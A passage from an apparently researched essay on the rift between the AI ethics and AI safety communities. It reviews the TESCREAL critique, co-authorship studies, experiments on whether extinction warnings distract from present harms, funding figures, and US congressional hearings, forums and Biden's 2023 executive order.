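But the boundary was not always so clear. Both sides can claim Wiener as a predecessor. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published research priorities that covered unemployment, privacy and the law as well as the control of advanced machines. Newcomers did not always see two fields. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 to work on safety. Häggström recalls Aaronson admitting that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, and had since learned that the two communities despised each other. Relations clearly got worse, but "schism" is the wrong word for that history.

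Bender (2026) has since gone further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-term. On this view, it would be strange to expect one field to study the dangers of AI, since a hiring program and an imagined superintelligence have little in common except the label.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI

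In April 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a harsher account of where the extinction warnings came from. They asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system that could do nearly anything a person can. They argued that AGI would be hard to make safe because engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, unlike one with a defined purpose. They attributed the pursuit of AGI to ideology.

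Gebru and Torres named seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to improve human beings, and longtermists give great weight to the people who might live in the distant future. They argued that these movements inherited much of their outlook from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, including its contempt for some groups of people. They thought that both the enthusiasts who want to build AGI quickly and the worriers who want to build it safely belonged to this tradition, which would mean that the people who warned of extinction had helped to start the race they feared.

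That last point has some support. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories talk about safety while racing ahead.

He rejects nearly everything else. He calls the method "grievance archaeology" because Gebru and Torres look for connections between present-day people and discredited ideas instead of answering the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, which could be true whatever its origins. He also accuses them of cutting the last 14 words of Hinton's reply to Rolling Stone, where Hinton said that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. The cut makes Hinton sound indifferent to present harms, when he was ranking two problems he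 takes seriously. Häggström is an open partisan of AI safety, but readers can check the full sentence in O'Neil's article.

Other critics object to the category itself. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who support both left-wing politics and human enhancement, argued in 2023 that the acronym groups together people with opposed politics and makes a loose set of acquaintances look like something close to a conspiracy. The account also does a poor job of explaining Hinton and Bengio, who became worried after decades of work on neural networks without belonging to any of the seven movements. The argument about testing does not depend on the history, and it is the part that an engineer who had never heard of eugenics would have to answer.

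### Counting the collaborations

Bender argued from history that the fields are separate, and two later studies measured how separate they are now. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that matched only by accident. From the remaining 6,442 papers, they calculated that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field.

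They also give the figure for each field, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. It looks odd that both are lower than the total. The reason is that a collaboration across the divide counts against both fields but only once in the total. The three percentages fit together if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each:

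- Safety: 47 / (47 + 17) = 73 percent
- Ethics: 36 / (36 + 17) = 68 percent
- Both together: (47 + 36) / 100 = 83 percent

Safety researchers fill about 55 percent of the places in these collaborations and ethics researchers 45 percent. If everyone chose partners without regard to field, about half of the collaborations (0.55² + 0.45²) would still stay within one field. The actual share is 83 percent, so researchers do prefer their own side, but only the difference between 50 and 83 percent needs explaining.

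The calculation also uses only two groups, although Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the authors in this network as having published on both subjects. The 83.1 percent figure must either leave out these authors' collaborations or assign each author to one side, and either way it makes the divide look cleaner than it is.

Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect the two fields also needs careful reading. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the field labels were shuffled at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, and little comes from the dispute. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 percent of pairs from opposite fields could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.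 The study left out journals and preprints. It also counted only joint authorship, so a safety researcher who reads and uses ethics papers every week but never writes one with an ethics researcher would look completely cut off.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers wrote rather than whom they wrote with. They collected 3,550 papers up to July 2025 and distinguished four ways of handling the tension between the fields: attacking the other side, disregarding it, coexisting politely, and working on shared problems, which they recommend. They classed almost all the papers as disregarding the other side. But they worked from titles and abstracts, which leave little room to discuss a neighbouring field, so a high figure was likely from the start. Many of the researchers may have discussed the other side in the full papers.

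Neither study can settle who warned first. The papers Roytburg and Miller studied begin in 2020, and the ethics papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied begin in 2018, the year *Gender Shades* appeared, so both studies miss Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 article and Sweeney's test of advertisements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded blog posts, where Yudkowsky published much of his early work.

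## 2021 to 2025: tests of whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

The complaint that superintelligence distracts people from present harms predates the letters of 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made it in *Nature* in 2016. Some specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that stories about existential risk, though important, might draw the public away from pressing current issues. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes to dispute. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

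The strongest form of the distraction argument can hold even if the warnings about extinction are sincere and correct. Institutions can deal with only a few things at once. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, as Blake Richards and three co-authors pointed out in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, so a danger that famous scientists rank above all others will attract people who have never studied it. A wrongful arrest looks minor compared with the death of everyone. Companies can then support rules for machines that do not exist yet, which costs them nothing today, while action on the systems they already sell is delayed and those systems continue to harm people.

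Even if attention is finite, extinction warnings do not necessarily reduce coverage of present harms. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 90 of them about present harms. Extinction then becomes news, the total doubles to 200, and the share about present harms falls to 70 percent, which is 140 articles, or 50 more than before. To call the extinction coverage a distraction, a critic would have to show that the newspaper would have published more than 140 articles about present harms without it. This is hard to show for 2023, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 raised interest in almost everything about AI.

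The evidence to look for also depends on what runs short:

- If it is public concern, people who read about extinction should come to care less about bias or lost jobs.
- If it is news space, articles about extinction should replace articles about discrimination, and not articles about football.
- If it is lawmakers' time, committees should drop or delay work on deployed systems.
- If it is research money, funders should move grants from one field to the other, or send new money to AI safety that AI ethics would otherwise have received.
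- If it is companies' willingness to accept regulation, they should offer rules on future systems as a way of avoiding rules on present ones.

### Complements and substitutes

The best-known theoretical reply came two years before the extinction statement. In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in an opinion article that people should worry about the AI already in use, not a future superintelligence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that the two sets of problems were "naturally aligned", though he admitted that he found much of the research on present-day risks unconvincing. The next day he addressed the distraction argument directly in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021).

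Alexander tried the same form of argument on other subjects. He argued that nobody tells people to stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead, because anger about one kind of abuse increases anger about the other. He added that nobody treats obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants as competing concerns, since they have too little in common. His closest parallels to AI were setting worry about nuclear war against worry about the civil war then going on in Ethiopia, and preparing for pandemics against treating pneumonia, which sounded just as odd to him. In economists' terms, two worries are complements if more of one increases demand for the other, and substitutes if more of one reduces it. He found it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk would be almost the only substitutes in public life.

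Alexander thought the argument made more sense for money, but that it was mistaken about the donors. The money for work on superintelligence came from people like Elon Musk and from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with humanity's survival. It did not come from a general "Center For AI" that would spend any savings on biased algorithms. Alexander expected the fund to turn to pandemics or nuclear war if it gave up on AI.

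An argument may hold for AI even if nobody makes it about pneumonia. Similar complaints also exist in other fields. Some campaigners against local pollution complain that climate change takes all the attention, and Alexander himself recalled an article calling for disability research money to be spent on supporting disabled people instead. His point about donors is stronger because anyone can check it against grant records.

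Two worries are most likely to compete when they draw on the same limited resource, such as a front page, a hearing or a budget earmarked for AI. They can also compete when their remedies differ. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing prejudice from training data, which might do nothing about a machine that escapes control. The worries reinforce each other when one remedy addresses both, as independent testing before release might, or when one harm contributes to the other. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued for such a link between present harms and existential risk in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). The pause letter cited this paper against Dori-Hacohen's wishes.

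### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested whether extinction warnings crowd out public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

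The experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

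All the participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures. Capability was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, likelihood was the chance they gave of its happening within ten years, and impact was how much they thought it would matter if it did. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings.

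| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
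| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the headlines had any effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

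The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people think AI was less capable of immediate harm, and in Study 1 they made people think it was more capable of it. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

One result suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not replicate it. Its estimate and unadjusted P value (0.45) imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small effect remains possible. Hoes accordingly made a weaker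 claim than the paper's title when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

The design limits how well the result applies to news coverage. Participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, but editors have limited space on the front page. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force people to choose, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Their control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that dropped an article about extinction would print another in its place, perhaps one about biased hiring.

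Participants also read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas research on the news media suggests that people come to see an issue as important through coverage repeated over months. Unlike survey participants, legislators meet lobbyists and have limited time for hearings, and foundation officers have to turn down most applications. An experiment on the public can show that hearing about extinction does not make people indifferent to bias, but not how it affects which hearings a committee holds.

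### A test of what moves people to act

A message test from October 2025 did force people to choose between warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their partners came from a campaign agency and a think tank. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, which each showed four of the 18 messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

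Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The mental health score is less reliable because one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average.

The test measured how persuasive the messages were, so it cannot show whether one theme crowds out another. But a theme that persuades people less than jobs and children do in a direct comparison is unlikely to be crowding them out. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

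They advised people who fear extinction to campaign on present harms, expecting this to create demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction. This is nearly the opposite of distracting from present harms, though AI ethics researchers who already feel they get too little credit may not welcome it.

### Counting articles and policy documents

News coverage of AI became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7 percent before the release to 44.8 percent afterwards. Language of warning became up to three times as common, and more articles mentioned unspecified "AI risks".

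News reports on the negative effects of AI covered social and legal harms far more often than existential risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, including 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI. About half of these (50.6 percent) covered social harms such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights problems. Only 7.24 percent (roughly 1,200 articles) covered existential risk, while discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent (roughly 2,100). An article could count under more than one category.

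These figures cover the whole period together, so they cannot show whether coverage of extinction displaced other coverage after March 2023. Allaham and colleagues also could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles they tried to collect, many because of paywalls, which probably excluded some of the newspapers that politicians read. A language model sorted the rest, and in a check against 1,060 examples sorted by hand, it had put 14.6 percent into a plainly wrong category. The count also gives an article on page 12 the same weight as one on the front page, where Hinton's warning appeared. There is also no single supply of news space, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that the mix of AI risks in the news differs between countries.

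A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), does follow the debate over time. It covers 74 newspaper opinion articles about AI published up to October 2023. The main argument concerned short-term risks in 31 of them, long-term risks in 11 and neither in 32. Both kinds of warning became more frequent after ChatGPT, but the short-term kind grew more. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles that did. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in the sample whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and her colleagues classified it. With so few articles from one country, the study shows little more than that warnings about long-term risk did not take over the Swedish debate.

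American state governments don't seem preoccupied with extinction either. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports of 18 state committees on AI. The reports often mentioned bias and misinformation, but few mentioned cyberattacks or weapons, and none discussed AI that pursues its own goals. However, the committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, which they treated briefly and vaguely.

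Optimism about AI may therefore draw more attention away from present harms than fear does. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where ten of the sixteen participants came from industry. They made broad claims about what AI might do one day, and the promised benefits came to outweigh current harms. The critics are right that talk of the future can distract from present harms, but much of the talk in these hearings was about curing diseases rather than extinction.

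Some lawmakers have adopted the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article also objects to both sides' priorities on behalf of poorer countries. It argues that rich countries' focus on existential risk encourages investment whose burdens fall elsewhere, and that the usual list of immediate harms fits poorer countries badly.

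### Grunewald's indicators

Erich Grunewald made the broadest attempt to test the argument with public data in late 2023. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the extinction camp. He compared five kinds of evidence and called each weak on its own.

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later was slight evidence that extinction warnings do crowd out present harms, since three of its four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Grunewald thought an international meeting would naturally focus on global dangers.

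Next he used Google searches from January 2022 on to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. For ten, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest rose for Emily Bender and for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. It fell for copyright, by 0.3 standard deviations, and for the phrase "AI ethics", by 0.1. He mentioned copyright as a possible exception but not "AI ethics", although the interval for that estimate also lies just below zero.

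His estimates hold only if nothing besides general interest in AI affected the different searches at the same time, which he admitted was unrealistic. The quarrel itself could have led people to search for both Bender and extinction. Searches for "AI ethics" were higher after the spring of 2023 than before it, so any negative effect was too small to stop the growth.

His third indicator was Twitter followers. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender all gained followers faster around the time of the extinction warnings. This shows that the warnings did not make their critics obscure, but people may follow someone for the argument and still learn little about wrongful arrests.

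For his fourth test, Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. The table shows the grants as yearly amounts because they run for different lengths of time.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford, DAIR (Gebru's institute) | $333,000 | $550,000 |
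| MacArthur, AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three grants grew. But foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these before the extinction statement. Two funders and three well-known recipients are also weak evidence about a whole field, and a less famous group could have lost its funding unnoticed.

His last indicator was a comparison with environmentalism. People often use this comparison against the distraction argument, because few conservationists complain that climate change distracts from other problems. He was not convinced, because most environmentalists accept the more speculative dangers of climate change, whereas many AI ethics researchers do not accept the danger of extinction at all. He concluded that the real disagreement was about the size of the risks, and that arguing over distraction drew attention away from it.

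### Money for both fields

Nobody appears to have published yearly totals that count both fields by the same rules. The large figures that are public mix single gifts with promises spread over years:

- The cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. The institute also works on nuclear war and other dangers, and the value of such tokens can change sharply before anyone sells them.
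- Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's present effects, without saying over how many years.
- Open Philanthropy, the largest regular funder of AI safety research, invited applications in February 2025 for about $40 million in grants for technical work.
- A group of foundations that included Ford and MacArthur announced $500 million over five years in October 2025, under the name Humanity AI. It covers education, culture and security as well as work and democracy, so only part of it is for AI ethics as defined here.

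Money for both fields grew, which rules out the crudest version of the argument. The donors also fit Alexander's description. Buterin and Open Philanthropy give because they worry about catastrophe, while Ford and MacArthur have long funded work on social justice. No one has shown that either group's giving drew money away from the other's field.

Public money is a harder case because one agency may pay for both kinds of research. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with Amazon from 2019, and in 2023 opened a programme of about the same size on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy. That comes closer to Alexander's imaginary "Center For AI". The outside partners make it less likely that money simply moves from one subject to the other, but they also let private donors influence which subjects a public agency takes up. Alex Hanna and Bender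 made a related complaint in Scientific American in 2023, that too much published AI research came from companies or from academic groups that depend on industry money.

These figures also don't count talented students who choose AI safety over AI ethics because it has more scholarships. AI ethics can lose students this way even if no foundation moves money away from it.

### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

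Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of extinction benefits the AI industry. They divided it into four supposed effects: hype and investment increase, executives dominate the debate, companies steer the debate towards future risks, and politicians legislate for those risks. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it comes at the expense of present problems. They judged the argument largely unsupported but allowed that some trade-offs may exist. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

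They noted that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and argued that ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear of extinction, which is probably right about 2023. But they went too far in saying there was no evidence that talk of extinction had ever increased investment, since Altman has credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding.

They also pointed out that tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products. But critics suspect that AI companies, unlike cigarette companies, gain from describing their products as terrifyingly powerful.

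OpenAI's public documents give the critics some support. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) found in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* that safety and risk dominate these documents, while the vocabulary of academic ethics is missing. But companies also use "safety" for matters such as abusive output, so the word alone does not show that they are shifting attention to extinction.

Other companies have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". A company that wants no new rules for its largest models has as much reason to make this argument as a rival has to talk about extinction. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to compare each company's public statements with its lobbyists' private requests on each bill.

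### Which versions survive

The evidence is strongest against the claim that fear of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. Narayanan had made the distraction argument against the pause letter. After Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had also come to doubt the argument as applied to policy, because he had seen AI safety and AI ethics campaigners benefit from each other's efforts even though they rarely cooperated.

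The evidence also counts, though less strongly, against the claims that extinction took over the news and that donors moved their money to extinction risk. It is still unknown whether present harms would have received more coverage or money without the extinction warnings, or how the warnings affected front pages, students' choice of field and companies' private lobbying.

No one has directly tested whether extinction warnings take lawmakers' time away from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves the question open for institutions, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Convincing evidence would be a bill or inquiry on deployed systems that a committee postponed to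 deal with extinction. Some people in AI safety believe the opposite, that concern about present harms takes time and money from work on extinction, but researchers have paid little attention to that possibility too.

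## 2023 to 2026: whose warnings reached hearings, institutes and law

Congress heard from AI ethics researchers four years before the extinction statement. On 22 May 2019 Joy Buolamwini and Clare Garvie, who had both published studies of face recognition, were among five witnesses who testified about it to the House Oversight and Reform Committee. Buolamwini asked for a moratorium on police use and a rule requiring federal agencies to disclose which face software they use. The hearing transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), records the Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, saying that police had probably scanned his face during the 2015 protests in Baltimore. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, compared the technology to George Orwell's *1984* and said the lack of regulation had to change. Cummings planned more hearings and a set of recommendations, but he died that October, and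 Congress did not pass a moratorium.

Five weeks after that hearing, Buolamwini testified again before the House Science Committee, alongside Meredith Whittaker and Jack Clark of OpenAI. According to the hearing's official record, the chairwoman opened by discussing discrimination in job advertisements and predictive policing. These legislators had noticed the warnings and largely agreed with them, but they did not act on them.

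AI companies also had early access. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman is on a June 2018 witness list for the same committee, which had also begun to ask about artificial general intelligence.

### Witnesses in 2019 and 2023

The table sorts the witnesses at those two 2019 hearings and at five prominent 2023 hearings by their main area of work. The first column of numbers includes civil liberties lawyers and human rights groups.

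| Hearing | AI ethics and rights | AI safety | Companies, investors, trade groups | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, House, face recognition | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| June 2019, House, effects on society | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| March 2023, Senate, risks and opportunities | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2023, Senate, rules for AI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| June 2023, House, national interest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| July 2023, Senate, principles for regulation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
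| September 2023, Senate, transparency | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

AI ethics and rights fell from six of nine places to four of 18, while AI safety rose from none to four and business from one to seven. Business therefore gained more places than AI safety. These figures count Dario Amodei of Anthropic under business. Counting him under AI safety instead would give AI safety five places and business six, a gain of five each.

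The comparison is rough, because one of the two hearings in 2019 was about civil liberties and so drew civil liberties witnesses. There were also many more hearings in 2023. The July hearing was already the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

Ethics researchers still appeared at hearings in 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", was on the witness list for March. In June Rumman Chowdhury, whom Twitter had laid off seven months earlier, testified to the House Science Committee (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). In September a Senate panel on transparency heard from Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, alongside two trade groups and a university dean, according to Hendrix's transcript of that hearing.

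The hearing that most people remember took place on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified in the Senate with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. At the same hour, and with less press coverage, another Senate committee heard from Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, about the government's own use of AI (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 2023). Eppink had sued Idaho over a formula that cut disabled people's care budgets.

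The senators at Altman's hearing, however, were not preoccupied with extinction. In his opening remarks, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, named disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice cloning as harms that had already appeared. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. He later read out Altman's 2015 sentence about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

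That changed on 25 July, when the same subcommittee heard Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Amodei. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists no other witnesses. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, remarks on how much of the session was about existential risk. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on such risks, praises the discussion but adds that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up.

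### The Senate's private forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Fortune (2023) put the number of guests at 165, which counts two people twice.

The first forum, on 13 September, shaped the public's impression of the series. About 60 percent of its 22 guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Ryan-Mosely, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, noted that early coverage had focused on Musk's talk of "civilizational risks". The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed out that Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had tested face software with Buolamwini, also attended, as did the head of the main American trade union federation.

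The mix of guests looks different once the eight less famous forums are included. Miller (2023) names everyone who attended them in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. Of their 143 places, about 27 went to people who study the social effects of AI or work for civil rights and digital rights groups. Only five went to people who work mainly on existential risk: Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky), and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project.

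These counts depend on who is included. Leaving out the rights groups reduces the 27 to about 14, and adding the safety leads from OpenAI and Anthropic raises the five to seven, but the order stays the same. Business was the largest single group, with 44 of the 108 places at the first six forums.

Invited researchers did not always get much time to speak. Margaret Mitchell, Cathy O'Neil and Arvind Narayanan attended the forum on "high impact" uses, where 16 guests shared two hours. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, got much of that time. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, had no chance to speak again about biased lending software. Mitchell wrote "EVERYTHING" when Miller asked which further topics she would have liked to discuss.

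The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by giving the 17 guests 30 seconds each to state their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Russell observed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Other guests argued that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger disasters. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of it, whereas more than 65 had come to hear the billionaires in September. If anyone drew senators away from the people who study discrimination, it was the executives.

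### Bletchley and a wider meaning of "existential"

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity and objected that it excluded the people most affected by AI, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm and borrowers profiled by postcode.

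The critics were right that the agenda was mostly about the most advanced models, but only partly right about the guests. The government had invited the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker had co-founded, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center. But a few research institutes could not represent the unions, and companies had many more seats than workers did. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned fairness, bias and privacy before "catastrophic" harm from the most advanced models.

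Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, disputed the use of the word "existential" in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She accepted that AI might endanger the existence of humanity, but asked whether it was not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures, or for a family when biased face recognition puts a young father in prison. Whittaker had used the word in the same way that spring.

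Harris announced an American AI safety institute in the same speech, and she did not ask her audience to choose between the two kinds of danger. She described present harms with some of the urgency that the extinction statement had given to the risk of extinction, but left open which danger a new institute or law should address first.

### Who paid for advisers in Congress

Some of the influence on Congress came through its staff. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Members of Congress have small staffs with little technical training, so a free expert can have a lot of influence. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards far-off dangers and towards licensing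 rules that suited the leading companies.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the funder had no say in choosing or placing fellows, and that fellows answered to the offices where they worked. This addresses the charge of direct control, but not the subtler worry that a funder shapes debate by deciding which kinds of expert get a salary. Bordelon's reporting did not show that any fellow had delayed a bill on discrimination.

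He reported in December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for other AI fellows in Congress through a long-established scientific association. So the companies did not depend on people worried about extinction to place their own experts there.

The RAND Corporation, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, is a clearer case of influence. In June its president, Jason Matheny, advised the House Science Committee that companies should report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Hendrix. Four months later President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above the same threshold. Politico found that RAND staff had helped draft that part of the order. The AI ethics side also had people in government. Alondra Nelson had led work on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" inside the White House in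 2022, and the order's civil rights provisions follow much of it.

### Biden's order and its revocation

The executive order Biden signed on 30 October 2023 drew on both sets of warnings, in different sections. The table shows what happened to the main warnings.

| Warning | What Biden ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and loss of control | Companies report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests | The duty ended with the order in January 2025 |
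| Biased decisions about jobs, homes and benefits | Agencies write guidance for employers, landlords and benefit offices | The guidance lost its backing, but the older laws against discrimination remain |
| Biased policing | The Justice Department reports on AI in criminal justice | The department published its report in December 2024 |
| Deceptive synthetic media | The Commerce Department studies labels and watermarks | The department published its findings in November 2024 |
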